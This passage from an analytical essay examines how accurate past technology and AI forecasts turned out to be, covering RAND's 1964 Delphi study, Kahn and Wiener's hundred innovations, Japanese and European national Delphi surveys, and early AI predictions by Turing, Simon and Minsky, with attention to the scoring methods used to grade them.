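The population panel erred in the opposite direction from most of the technology panels. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000 and about 8 billion in 2100. The actual population was about 6.1 billion in 2000 and reached 8 billion in 2022. Gordon and Helmer noticed at the time that the panel's whole middle range lay below a simple extension of past growth. World population was then about 3.1 billion and growing by roughly 2% a year. Extending that growth would have given 6.4 billion in 2000, much closer to the actual figure than the panel's forecast.

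RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), is more favourable to the study. It lists artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automated translators among many predictions that came true, but does not compare when they came true with the dates the panels gave. It therefore tests whether the experts could imagine the right things, but not the accuracy of their timing, which is the main claim of a staged table. Bauman also attributes the prediction of gravity control to one panellist, although the science panel as a whole gave it a median date of 2063.

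#### Mullins's score for the study

Mullins credits the RAND study with 11 hits among 61 checked forecasts, which is 18.0%, but prints the rate as 16.4%. That lower figure is the rate for expert panels as a method, which had 10 hits in 61 forecasts. Sixty of those panel forecasts came from RAND and one from a US intelligence report. The team classed the forecast behind RAND's eleventh hit as a scenario.

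RAND's score of 18% is the lowest of any document with more than one checked forecast. The next lowest is a 1980 United Nations study of agriculture, with 2 hits in 10. Mullins also gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1990 report a rate of 6.7%, but it had 4 hits in 15, which is 27%. The hit counts for all the documents add up to the study's total of 152, so the mistakes seem to be in the percentages.

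Vague wording alone does not explain RAND's low score. Mullins's team needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation to grade about 46% of the RAND forecasts, only slightly above the 41% for the whole sample. The same was true of 79% of the forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space*, yet 68% of those were hits. A grader can interpret a vague forecast generously as well as harshly.

The choice of dates probably lowered the measured accuracy more. Mullins's team appears to have scored the summary chapters on 1984 and 2000 instead of the panels' own rows. For example, it dated general immunisation to 2000, but the science panel's median was 1994. The summaries describe things that would exist by a given year, but an event that comes much earlier counts as a miss under the 30% rule. The satellite network arrived one year after the space panel's date of 1968, but the forecast would count as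 a miss if scored against the 1984 chapter, because the network would be 15 years early.

The summaries also dropped details that determined what a row meant. For example, the weapons panel's full entry for the rocket weapon that looked like a bazooka described cheap, silent, plastic projectiles that a soldier could light with a match and fire singly or in groups.

The weather control forecast seems to have had the same problem. Mullins removed as an outlier a RAND forecast about "temperature", which was due in 2000 and supposedly fulfilled in 1971. This seems to be the weather control forecast, because it comes directly before immunisation in the team's numbering, as weather control does in the chapter on 2000. The forecast in that chapter is only that regional weather control will be past the experimental stage, which an early cloud-seeding programme might satisfy. The science panel had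 asked for a substantial effect on regional weather at acceptable cost, and nobody has achieved that.

Even perfect dating would raise RAND's hit rate to only 33%, because two thirds of the events in the trimmed panel sample had not happened at all.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, in 1961. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Every item has the same deadline, so the list can be used to test whether Kahn and Wiener picked the right innovations, but not whether they had the order or the intervals right.

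Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list after the deadline. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the procedure in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds rated each item independently on a five-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
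|---|---|
| 1 | A remarkable prediction that has come true |
| 2 | A good prediction that has come true |
| 3 | Has not happened yet but might |
| 4 | Wrong |
| 5 | So wrong that the rater wonders what the authors were thinking |

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted an item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items passed.

Averaging can give odd results on this scale. If four raters give an item a 1 and four give it a 3, it averages 2 and passes, although half the panel thinks it has not happened. An item that seven of the eight raters think came true can still fail, because seven 2s and one 3 average 2.125. The scale also mixes two judgements, whether a prediction came true and, in the choice between a 1 and a 2, how impressive it was. The 45% is therefore rough, and some items near the cutoff could have passed or failed.

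The best-rated items were cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and varied uses of lasers. The lowest-rated were human hibernation for both short and long periods, nuclear explosives for mining and power, and inexpensive defence against ballistic missiles. The raters agreed most on items with a plain meaning, such as satellite broadcasting, and least on items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

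Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than this result justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They followed the hundred with 25 "less likely" possibilities, on which they would accept even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies chances of 17% to 83%, so they must have thought the items in the main hundred were more than 83% likely. This is evidence against a weaker reading of their claim, which Muehlhauser considers because many of the items are radical and Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

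That overconfidence worsens the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who gave all 100 items a 90% chance and saw 45 come true would score 0.45, while one who gave every item a 50% chance would score 0.25. Even people with no training usually do better than Kahn and Wiener did. Muehlhauser notes that when they say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly difficult quiz question, they are typically correct 70–80% of the time.

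Albright also sorted the innovations into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but no other field exceeded 50%. Even 80% was below the confidence that Kahn and Wiener had expressed in the whole list.

Mullins found 12 hits among 32 forecasts from the same book, or 38%. This result is not directly comparable with Albright's, partly because Mullins's sample went beyond the hundred innovations to include forecasts about population and the labour force. The scoring also differed. For a 33-year forecast, Mullins's 30% rule accepts arrivals from 1991 to 2009, so it would count an innovation that reached the market in 2005 but not one that did so in 1980. Albright's raters would do the opposite. With only 32 forecasts, the gap of seven percentage points could also be due to chance.

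### Forecasts of military technology

In 2011 the Pentagon's research and engineering office commissioned the consultancy that later carried out Mullins's study to analyse 300 technology forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau, Mullins and colleagues (2013) published the results in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and accuracy fell as the time horizon grew. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, though that comparison can include only events that have happened.

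Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technology were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data. Government documents needed more interpretation than other sources but had similar success rates, which is another sign that vague forecasts do not always score lower.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more favourable verdict in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. They assessed several authors' 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020, from unmanned systems and electronic warfare to guns and missiles. Experts rated each statement's accuracy, and the average rating was 0.76. Forecasts about acquiring and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects.

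The average rating of 0.76 includes partial credit, so it does not mean that 76% of the forecasts came true on time. A statement that experts consider mostly right earns most of a point, whereas Mullins's rule would count it as either a hit or a miss. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts named directions of research that had materialised or remained promising. That may be useful to a research manager deciding what to fund, but when scoring a timeline, "still promising" after more than 20 years means that the event has not happened. The assessment also appeared two years before the forecasts' target date, so some verdicts had to be provisional. Kott and Perconti recommend judging such forecasts by how ready a technology is for use, which would make the standard stricter and easier to compare.

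### Why forecasts about computing did better

Albright suggests that steady trends such as Moore's law may have made computing easier to predict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, this doubling made computing cheaper at a fairly regular rate.

A regular trend makes forecasting easier because large mistakes about cost become modest mistakes about time. If an application will become practical once computing is 1,000 times cheaper, that takes about ten halvings of cost, or 20 years if the cost halves every two years. If the application actually needs computing to be 10,000 times cheaper, it arrives less than seven years later than forecast. Few other technologies in the 1960s had such a regular trend. The cost of reaching orbit did not halve every two years, and forecasters had no curve they could use to date general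 immunisation.

The military studies support part of this explanation. They cover different forecasters and later decades, and they also found that forecasts about information technology did better, so Albright's result was not peculiar to Kahn and Wiener's list. Mullins's finding that quantitative trend forecasts did well fits too. The robotics result in Fye and colleagues fits less well, because motors, sensors and batteries did not improve as fast as computer chips.

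RAND's computing forecasts varied in accuracy, even though the technologies all benefited from the same cheap hardware. Searching legal records needed storage, processing and a telephone line, and it arrived roughly on time. The IQ machine and the grammatical translator came decades late. They also needed a way to program a machine to understand language, which nobody had in 1964, and Moore's law could not be used to predict when someone would find one. Ray Kurzweil also relied heavily on computing trends, yet outside volunteers rated fewer than half of his predictions as true or mostly true.

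Some of Albright's 80% may also reflect easy questions. Lasers, communications satellites and business computers all existed by 1967, so several of the best-rated items predicted only that an existing invention would spread. Nobody asked other experts at the time how likely the same items were, so we can't tell how much of the score came from a predictable field and how much from safe predictions. Steady trends probably did help, mainly where the chief obstacle was the price of hardware. They are much weaker support for a table row that also depends on solving an open problem.

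### Forecasting methods compared

Mullins compared forecasting methods as well as documents. Quantitative trend analysis extends a measured trend into the future, while qualitative trend analysis relies on the analyst's judgement of where developments are heading. Models calculate how several quantities will affect one another. The last two columns distinguish forecasting something that doesn't happen from getting its date wrong. They exclude the outliers Mullins removed.

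| Method | Hits / checked | Hit rate | Documents | Share of events that happened | Share of those that were hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 / 80 | 48% | 3 | 67% | 73% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 / 37 | 41% | 1 | 69% | 60% |
| Models | 41 / 109 | 38% | 5 | 59% | 65% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 / 133 | 30% | 4 | 50% | 63% |
| Expert panels | 10 / 61 | 16% | Almost all from 1 | 33% | 53% |

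Two further methods had only seven or eight forecasts each, too few to judge.

The expert panels went wrong mainly by choosing events that did not happen. If their events had happened as often as those in the quantitative forecasts, with no improvement in timing, their hit rate would have been about 35%. Better timing alone would have raised it to only about 24%.

This contradicts one of the best-known conclusions of Fye and colleagues, that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In their sample, expert methods produced the most forecasts whose events had happened. In Mullins's sample, the experts were worst at both. The earlier sample included short-range forecasts, and an expert can often see what laboratories and companies will finish within a few years. RAND's panels were asked for breakthroughs up to fifty years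 away. Experts may therefore be good at judging whether near events will happen, but not distant ones.

Mullins reports strong statistical evidence (p = 0.0001) that quantitative trends beat expert panels. But the test treats each forecast as an independent trial of its method, and all but one of the panel forecasts came from RAND. The test therefore shows that the RAND study did worse than three particular documents, and does not establish how a different panel would have done.

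Results for a single method also vary widely between documents. Among the quantitative trend forecasts, NASA's *Outlook for Space* scored 68%, a United Nations study of urban population 43%, and the study of agriculture 20%. Some of the difference between methods comes from their subject matter. A growing city will usually reach a given population eventually, so a trend forecast of its size is usually wrong only about the date, whereas a fusion power station may never be built. The record of trend forecasting is therefore little help in judging the rows of a table that predict inventions of that kind, though it is relevant to rows that project a trend.

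### How much lead time matters

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell with lead time, while Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. The findings are compatible because the studies covered different ranges. Fye and colleagues compared forecasts of more than 10 years with shorter ones, whereas Mullins excluded forecasts under 10 years and so could not detect a decline within the first decade.

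The lack of a difference in hit rates beyond ten years is also weaker evidence than it looks. Under the 30% rule, the same hit rate at a longer range still means larger errors in years. Only 47 of the checked forecasts were for exactly ten years, so their 34% hit rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The longer forecasts also include many about population, which changes slowly, so an easier subject may have offset the longer range.

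The most distant expert-panel forecasts did worst. About 15 of the 61 looked more than 35 years ahead, and Mullins records all of those as failures and 10 of the other 46 as successes. If lead time made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about one time in twenty. The dating problems in the RAND sample make even this result uncertain. Gene therapy, which the science panel expected in 2000, looks like a successful forecast made more than 35 years ahead, so Mullins's team must either have left it unchecked or read it differently.

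## How national Delphi surveys in Japan and Europe turned out

Only about a fifth of the topics in Japan's early national surveys had fully come true by the end of 2009. The surveys have a much better reputation than RAND's 1964 study, which Mullins scored at 18%. The Japanese organisers report that about 70% of the topics came true, but that figure includes partial successes and ignores how late they came. Experts in Britain also gave dates that were mostly too early, and research on German and Austrian surveys suggests that the people closest to a technology are the most optimistic about it.

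### Japan's surveys and their graders

The Japanese surveys, which look about 30 years ahead, grew from 644 topics in 1971 to 1,149 in 1992, and between 1,316 and 2,482 experts answered the final round. Experts skip topics they know nothing about, so each forecast date comes from far fewer people. In the ninth survey, 2,900 experts took part, but topics averaged between 78 and 210 answers, depending on the field.

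The fullest assessment of the first five surveys is in *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), by the government's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which has run the surveys since the fifth. NISTEP divided 4,320 old topics among the twelve expert panels that were also preparing the ninth survey. The 135 panel members came from universities, companies and public research institutes rather than NISTEP's own staff. They judged whether each topic had been realised, partly realised or not realised by the end of 2009, and gave their reasons. Topics that graders had already called fully realised in 2004 kept that verdict.

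By 2009, the forecasts in the oldest survey had had almost four decades to come true, and those in the newest less than two. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), which helped NISTEP run the ninth survey, made a fairer comparison in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* by using assessments made when each survey was about 20 years old. The table gives both sets of results as percentages of the topics assessed.

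| Survey | Topics | Final-round respondents | After about 20 years: fully / partly / not realised | By the end of 2009: fully / partly / not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | 28 / 36 / 36 | 35 / 36 / 28 |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | 21 / 63 / 16 | 29 / 40 / 31 |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | 20 / 51 / 29 | 25 / 49 / 26 |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | 16 / 55 / 29 | 17 / 52 / 31 |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | 10 / 58 / 32 | 10 / 60 / 31 |

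### What the 70% measures

Of the 4,052 topics that NISTEP counted across the five surveys, the panels judged 21% fully realised, 49% partly realised and 30% not realised. Topics that were only partly realised therefore make up most of the combined 70%.

A topic could count as partly realised because only some of its claims had come true, because its wording was so loose that the verdict depended on the reading, or because engineers had achieved only some of what it demanded. The panels applied this category generously. By 2009 they had given partial credit to three things that were not yet available: AI that mimics the brain's thought process (which the 1992 survey expected in 2017), an explanation of how ageing works (expected in 2013), and even bringing the Earth's heat budget into balance (expected in 2016).

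The choice of topics also raised the success rate slightly. NISTEP included topics with forecast dates of 2010 or later only if they had already happened at least partly. In the 1992 survey, 227 topics had such late dates, and NISTEP counted 73 of them as successes and left out the other 154. Counting only the 922 topics due by 2009 gives a success rate of 67% rather than 69%.

The larger problem is that the assessors did not compare forecast years with actual years because, Yokoo explains, it was often hard to say when a topic had come true. A development that experts in 1971 expected in 1980 would count as a success even if it arrived in 2009, 29 years late. The share of topics that arrived by their forecast dates is therefore at most 70%, and could be much lower.

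The strict figures allow a rough test of calibration. If each median date is read as the date by which a topic had a 50% chance of arriving, about half the topics should have arrived by their forecast dates. Only 21% had fully arrived at all, so at most 21% had done so by their forecast dates, and on this strict count the experts' dates were clearly too early. If partial successes are included, up to 70% could have arrived by their forecast dates, and the results no longer show whether the dates were too early or too late.

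NISTEP also found that topics with earlier dates came true more often. In the surveys of 1971, 1977 and 1982, at least partial success was more common the shorter the lead time:

| Forecast lead time | Share at least partly realised by 2009 |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 years | Over 80% |
| 16–20 years | About 70% |
| 21–25 years | About 50% |
| 25–30 years | Over 30% |

NISTEP concluded that forecasts of the near future were more accurate, but those forecasts also had more time to come true after their dates had passed. A topic that the 1971 survey expected in 1980 had 29 extra years, while one expected in 2000 had nine. Nearer events are probably easier to foresee, but these results cannot show how much easier. To measure that, graders would have to check every topic the same number of years after its forecast date.

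Assessments of the 1977 survey show that partial credit can be unstable. In 1994, graders judged 84% of its topics at least partly realised, but by 2009 the figure was 69%. Since a technology rarely becomes less realised over time, either the later panels withdrew credit that the earlier graders had given, or the two assessments covered different topics. The share judged fully realised rose over the same period, from 21% to 29%, as one would expect.

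### Why full successes became rarer

About 20 years after each survey, 28% of the topics from 1971 had fully come true, but only 10% of those from 1992. A change in the kind of topic may explain the drop. The Institute for Future Engineering notes that later surveys had more topics about understanding a mechanism or about a technology's widespread use. Graders often call topics about widespread use partly realised, because it depends on social conditions and is hard to judge. Another possible explanation is that later surveys had fewer topics with early forecast dates. The institute's figures allow a test of both explanations.

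| Survey | Fully realised after about 20 years | Topics about understanding or widespread use | Topics forecast for the short term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 20% | 24% |
| 1977 | 21% | 27% | 32% |
| 1982 | 20% | 33% | 27% |
| 1987 | 16% | 30% | 13% |
| 1992 | 10% | 33% | 2% |

The change in the kind of topic can explain only a small part of the fall. Even if graders had never called a topic about understanding or widespread use fully realised, and all other topics had kept their 1971 success rate, the overall rate would have dropped from 28% to about 23%, still far above 10%. The rate of full success also halved between the 1982 and 1992 surveys, although these topics made up a third of both.

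The loss of short-term topics fits the fall in full successes much better. From 1977 onwards, full successes became rarer as short-term topics did. This is expected because a topic due in five years can arrive 15 years late and still count in a 20-year assessment, while one due in 18 years can be only two years late. The 1971 survey is the exception, with fewer short-term topics than the 1977 survey but more full successes. The people who first graded it used the middle category much less, so they may have marked as fully realised some topics that later graders would have called partial. With only five surveys to compare, none of this is certain, but the fall is only weak evidence that Japanese experts became worse at forecasting.

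The institute also notes, in the 1992 survey's favour, that the few topics that had fully come true were ones respondents considered important. In the 1971 survey, many of the important topics had not happened. This difference may matter to a government choosing what to fund, but it does not make the dates more accurate.

A more recent assessment, which the Institute for Future Engineering carried out for NISTEP, also found that about 70% of topics had been at least partly realised. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) covered 1,596 topics. Most came from the sixth and seventh surveys, of 1997 and 2001, and the other 147 were topics from the 1992 survey that earlier graders had marked as unrealised. The team first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then sent unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and finally had specialists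 review the verdicts.

This procedure leaves others more evidence to check than a panel member's judgement does. But the 70% again includes partial successes. In the older surveys, that total stayed near 70% while full successes fell from 35% to 10%, so a steady total doesn't show that the forecasts were equally good.

### Which fields did well, and why topics failed

The ranking of fields depends on whether partial successes count. These are the results for some fields in the 1992 survey, as NISTEP assessed them at the end of 2009:

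| Field | Fully realised | Partly realised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications | 34% | 33% | 67% |
| Energy | 27% | 30% | 57% |
| Transport | 13% | 49% | 62% |
| Life science | 7% | 80% | 87% |
| Environment | 7% | 80% | 87% |
| Space | 4% | 54% | 58% |
| Health and medicine | 2% | 60% | 62% |

Life science and environment topics did best when partial successes are counted, but communications topics led by a wide margin on full successes alone. Information and communications topics also had high rates of full success in the earlier surveys, which agrees with the American finding that computing forecasts did better than others. This may be partly because such topics are easier to judge, since an engineer can check whether a network connects two countries, while biologists can disagree for years about whether they have explained ageing. Energy and transport topics did poorly across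 the five surveys when partial successes are counted, though the 1992 energy topics had the second-highest rate of full success.

When a topic had not come true, the panels chose among five reasons. Yokoo gives examples of each:

| Reason | Topic | Survey | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | HIV vaccine | 1992 | 2003 |
| Social obstacles | Organ transplants nearly as common in Japan as in Europe and the United States | 1992 | 2001 |
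| Cost | Practical power generation from gasified coal in a combined cycle | 1992 | 2005 |
| Substitute technology | Widespread car navigation using an optical-fibre gyrocompass | 1992 | 2004 |
| Lack of need | Widespread electronic newspapers delivered by broadcast signals | 1987 | 2001 |

Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, and the panels cited it for more than 75% of the failures in health and medicine. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction, space and ocean technology, which depend on large installations. Substitute technologies mattered most in communications. In the 1971 and 1977 surveys, which had more topics about society, social obstacles and lack of need accounted for a larger share of the failures.

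What a missed date means depends on why it was missed. A technical failure may only be a delay, and some of these topics reappeared with later dates in one survey after another. If a substitute has taken over, the original technology may never arrive, even though people have what they wanted. Drivers got navigation from satellites, and readers got electronic newspapers over the internet. The forecasters correctly predicted these uses but not the technologies that would provide them, so a row that names a particular technology can fail even when its purpose is fulfilled.

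One word can determine whether a forecast counts as realised. Respondents to the 1992 survey expected large amorphous silicon solar cells with an efficiency above 20% by 2004, and the panels that assessed this forecast marked it as unrealised. Manufacturers now sell large solar panels above that efficiency, but they make them from crystalline silicon. By the ninth survey, the organisers had removed the material from the topic.

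Lack of need can also be temporary. Respondents to the 1977 survey expected practical programming by voice in 1996, and the panels attributed its failure to low demand. People can now dictate instructions to AI systems that write software. A grader should therefore treat "not needed" as a judgment about demand at the time.

### The cloning forecast

Experts also gave some breakthroughs dates that were too late. In Japan's sixth survey, they expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. The second round closed in December 1996, two months before researchers in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Dolly had been born in July 1996, a month before the first round began.

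The signed timing error is −19 years, the forecast's whole lead time. Respondents to the 1971 survey came much closer. They expected a technique for cloning laboratory animals from body cells in 2000, and researchers produced the first mouse cloned from an adult cell in 1997. The later experts gave a less accurate date despite 25 more years of knowledge, though their forecast was for farm animals rather than laboratory ones.

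Yokoo considers this a typical case in which the median doesn't show the views of a far-sighted minority. Suppose 100 experts answer and 90 of them choose dates around 2015. The median would be the same whether the other ten said 1997 or 2010. The range that holds the middle half of the answers would not show their views either, because it leaves out the earliest quarter. A reader needs the full distribution of answers to see such a minority.

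Dolly shows that a survey of active researchers can miss work already under way in another laboratory. But it does not prove that a minority of respondents expected cloning sooner. Perhaps almost all of them expected it to take decades, in which case the full distribution of answers would have been equally misleading.

Other early arrivals in the Japanese record were mostly partial. In the 1992 survey, 73 topics forecast for 2010 or later came early, but the panels judged only five of them fully realised. Of the 46 life science topics with dates that late, 29 came early, compared with two of 20 in energy and one of 19 in space. Yokoo suggests that experts may assume biological problems take a long time. That is plausible, but graders also gave the most partial credit in life science.

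One of the five full successes was the sequencing of all human chromosomes, which the 1992 survey forecast for 2010. The Human Genome Project announced in 2003 that the sequencing was complete, seven years earlier than forecast. But about 8% of the sequence was still missing, and researchers did not publish a complete genome until 2022, so under a strict reading the forecast was 12 years too early.

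### Britain's survey and two explanations for its dates

Britain began its own large survey in the 1990s as part of the Technology Foresight Programme. Respondents expected about two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, found that only a fraction had done so by 2006. This test was harder than the Japanese one because it allowed little time after the forecast dates. A statement that came true in 2015 would fail Brandes's assessment, but a comparable Japanese topic could still pass an assessment made decades later.

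Brandes considers two explanations for the early dates. Experts may believe the dates they give but underestimate the obstacles, or they may give early dates to make their field look promising. Governments use these surveys to set research priorities, so a field that seems close to success may attract more money.

An individual respondent gains little by answering strategically, because responses are anonymous and one answer barely moves the median of a hundred. Strategic answers would have a larger effect if most specialists in a field shared the same interest and skewed their dates in the same direction, even without coordinating. Optimism is the simpler explanation because it requires no such incentive and can also account for early dates on topics where nobody stands to gain, though both can contribute.

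Optimism and exaggeration both make forecasts too early, so a reader who only wants to correct the dates doesn't need to tell them apart. Someone designing a survey does, because showing experts how earlier forecasts turned out might reduce optimism but would not remove a reason to exaggerate.

### Do the best-informed experts give the earliest dates?

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, looked for optimism bias among experts in the German technology Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998. Respondents had rated their own knowledge of each topic, and those who rated it more highly were more optimistic. The effect was strongest among self-described top experts who worked in business rather than in universities or public administration. They were especially optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how novel it was and whether their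 country could lead in exploiting it.

Tichy attributes this bias to the experts' involvement in their subject and to their underestimating how hard it is to put innovations into practice and spread them. He found that the bias was stronger for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, which supports his explanation. The main obstacle to such innovations is more likely to be getting customers, regulators or colleagues to accept them than solving a scientific problem.

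However, Tichy compared groups of experts with one another and did not check their forecasts against outcomes. His results show that insiders were more optimistic than other respondents, but not that they were less accurate. The optimists will have been right about any innovation that arrives early. Brandes's finding makes it less likely that optimists are generally right, because the British survey's dates were too early even with all respondents included. But that finding comes from another country and does not separate the insiders' answers from the rest.

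Tichy recommends panels that mix people with different levels of knowledge and different employers. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, argued nearly the opposite from Japan's 1992 survey, concluding that expert-only panels would give more reliable results. They published five years after the survey, when only a few of its topics were due, so they could not establish which respondents gave more accurate dates either. Most of those topics are due by now, so comparing specialists' and non-specialists' answers with the actual dates would test this directly.

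Japan's ninth survey shows little sign of a general business bias. NISTEP compared respondents from companies, universities and public research institutes, and for most topics their median dates differed by less than five years. In the space and earth sciences group, university respondents more often gave the earlier dates for technical success. NISTEP compared everyone in each sector rather than only the top experts, so this is not a close replication of Tichy's study. Respondents also chose from periods of five or ten years instead of single years, which makes small differences hard to detect.

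### How large surveys handle their answers

The published dates also look more precise than they are, because the answer periods were coarse. In the ninth survey, an expert who expected a date in the 2020s could tick only "2021–2030". When NISTEP published a median such as 2023, it was estimating a point within that decade, not reporting a year that experts had named.

Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022) found similar problems more widely in *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*. The surveys had about 2,000 participants on average and up to about 450 items. The reviewers criticised how organisers summarised numerical answers between rounds and reported the final ones. Organisers also seldom asked for the reasons behind an answer, and when they did, they often handled those reasons poorly in the next round.

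The case for asking experts twice is weaker when they don't see the reasons behind each other's answers. RAND's panel members saw the dissenters' arguments and could learn from them, but an expert who sees only the group's numbers learns what the majority thinks without learning why.

Belton and colleagues suspect that these choices had political aims. A government may want to show that thousands of experts took part, and collecting and summarising reasons from so many people on hundreds of topics would be a huge task. Their review covers how organisers ran the surveys, not whether the forecasts came true, so it doesn't show how much these choices reduced accuracy. But it is a reason not to treat a date as more reliable merely because 2,000 people took part.

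## Predictions of computing and AI milestones from 1950 to 2015

The best-known predicted dates for AI milestones came from individual scientists rather than large surveys. Most were decades too early, but many of these scientists' colleagues expected slower progress. Forecasts of computer hardware were much more accurate than forecasts of what programs would do with it.

### Turing, Simon, Newell and Minsky

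In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted how well computers would play it in about fifty years. In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon presented them in an address published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The table also includes later predictions by Simon and by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced these later predictions to their original sources.

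| Forecaster | Predicted event | Forecast date | Actual date | Signed timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, an average interrogator has at most a 70% chance of identifying the computer | About 2000 | 2014 or 2025 | +14 or +25 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer is "the world's chess champion" | 1967 | 1997 | +30 |
| | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | 1996 or the 2020s | +29 or at least +53 |
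| | Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | 1990s | +23 to +32 |
| | Most theories in psychology are programs, or statements about programs | 1967 | Not yet | At least +59 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Not yet | At least +46 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" within a generation | About 1997 | 2020s at the earliest | At least +23 |

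Turing's threshold requires interrogators to be wrong at least 30% of the time. In 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman fooled ten of 30 judges, but it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute tests with Turing's arrangement of one interrogator and two hidden players. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The better date for meeting the threshold is 2025 if the grader thinks the boy's persona made the 2014 test too easy.

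The chess date is clearer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, so the event took four times as long as Simon and Newell had forecast. Deep Blue did not win the title, because computers could not compete for it, but Simon and Newell had allowed for this with the condition "unless the rules bar it from competition". Their forecast would have failed in 1967 even if computers had been eligible, because the best program then played like an ordinary club player.

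Whether the theorem forecast came true depends on how strictly one reads "discover". In 1996, a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. But a person had posed the problem, and a strict reading would require the machine to find the theorem as well as prove it. The verdict on the music forecast depends on which critics one asks. By the 1990s, David Cope's programs were writing convincing imitations of Bach, which some musicians admired and others dismissed.

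The psychology forecast is the hardest to grade. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give its full wording, which counts theories that are "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" as well as theories that are programs. Many psychologists did come to describe the mind as an information processor, so a generous grader could give partial credit, but most theories in the field are still neither programs nor statements about them.

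Simon qualified his optimism by warning the audience that successful programs of this kind were still very few, according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which quotes the address at length. But he gave his predictions without probabilities, so the warning doesn't change how a grader should score them.

#### Simon's twenty-year forecast

Writers often date Simon's forecast about "any work" to 1965, when he republished it in a book. Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon was forecasting anything like human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face service.

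That context is a weaker defense of Simon's prediction than it seems. Comparative advantage concerns which jobs people do relatively well, so people could have one even if machines were better at every job. Simon wrote that machines would "technologically" be capable of any work, then separately discussed what people would do "economically". The technological claim failed, but his economic forecast did better, since work in untidy physical surroundings has been hard to automate.

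#### The remark attributed to Minsky

The report of the period's most extreme forecast is probably unreliable. In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up".

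Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt Darrach. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot at the centre of the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, but Raphael said the team never demonstrated it to him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky may still have made the remark, but a grader should leave it out of any average.

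Minsky's own writing is more reliable evidence, and it was still very optimistic. In 1961, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967, he forecast a solution within a generation, which means by about 1997 if a generation is thirty years. Minsky later said that around 1970 he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981, so Minsky may have been remembering his later opinion.

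The mathematician I. J. Good, another early forecaster, guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970, he had postponed his central date by 16 years and expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

### Two expert surveys from the early 1970s

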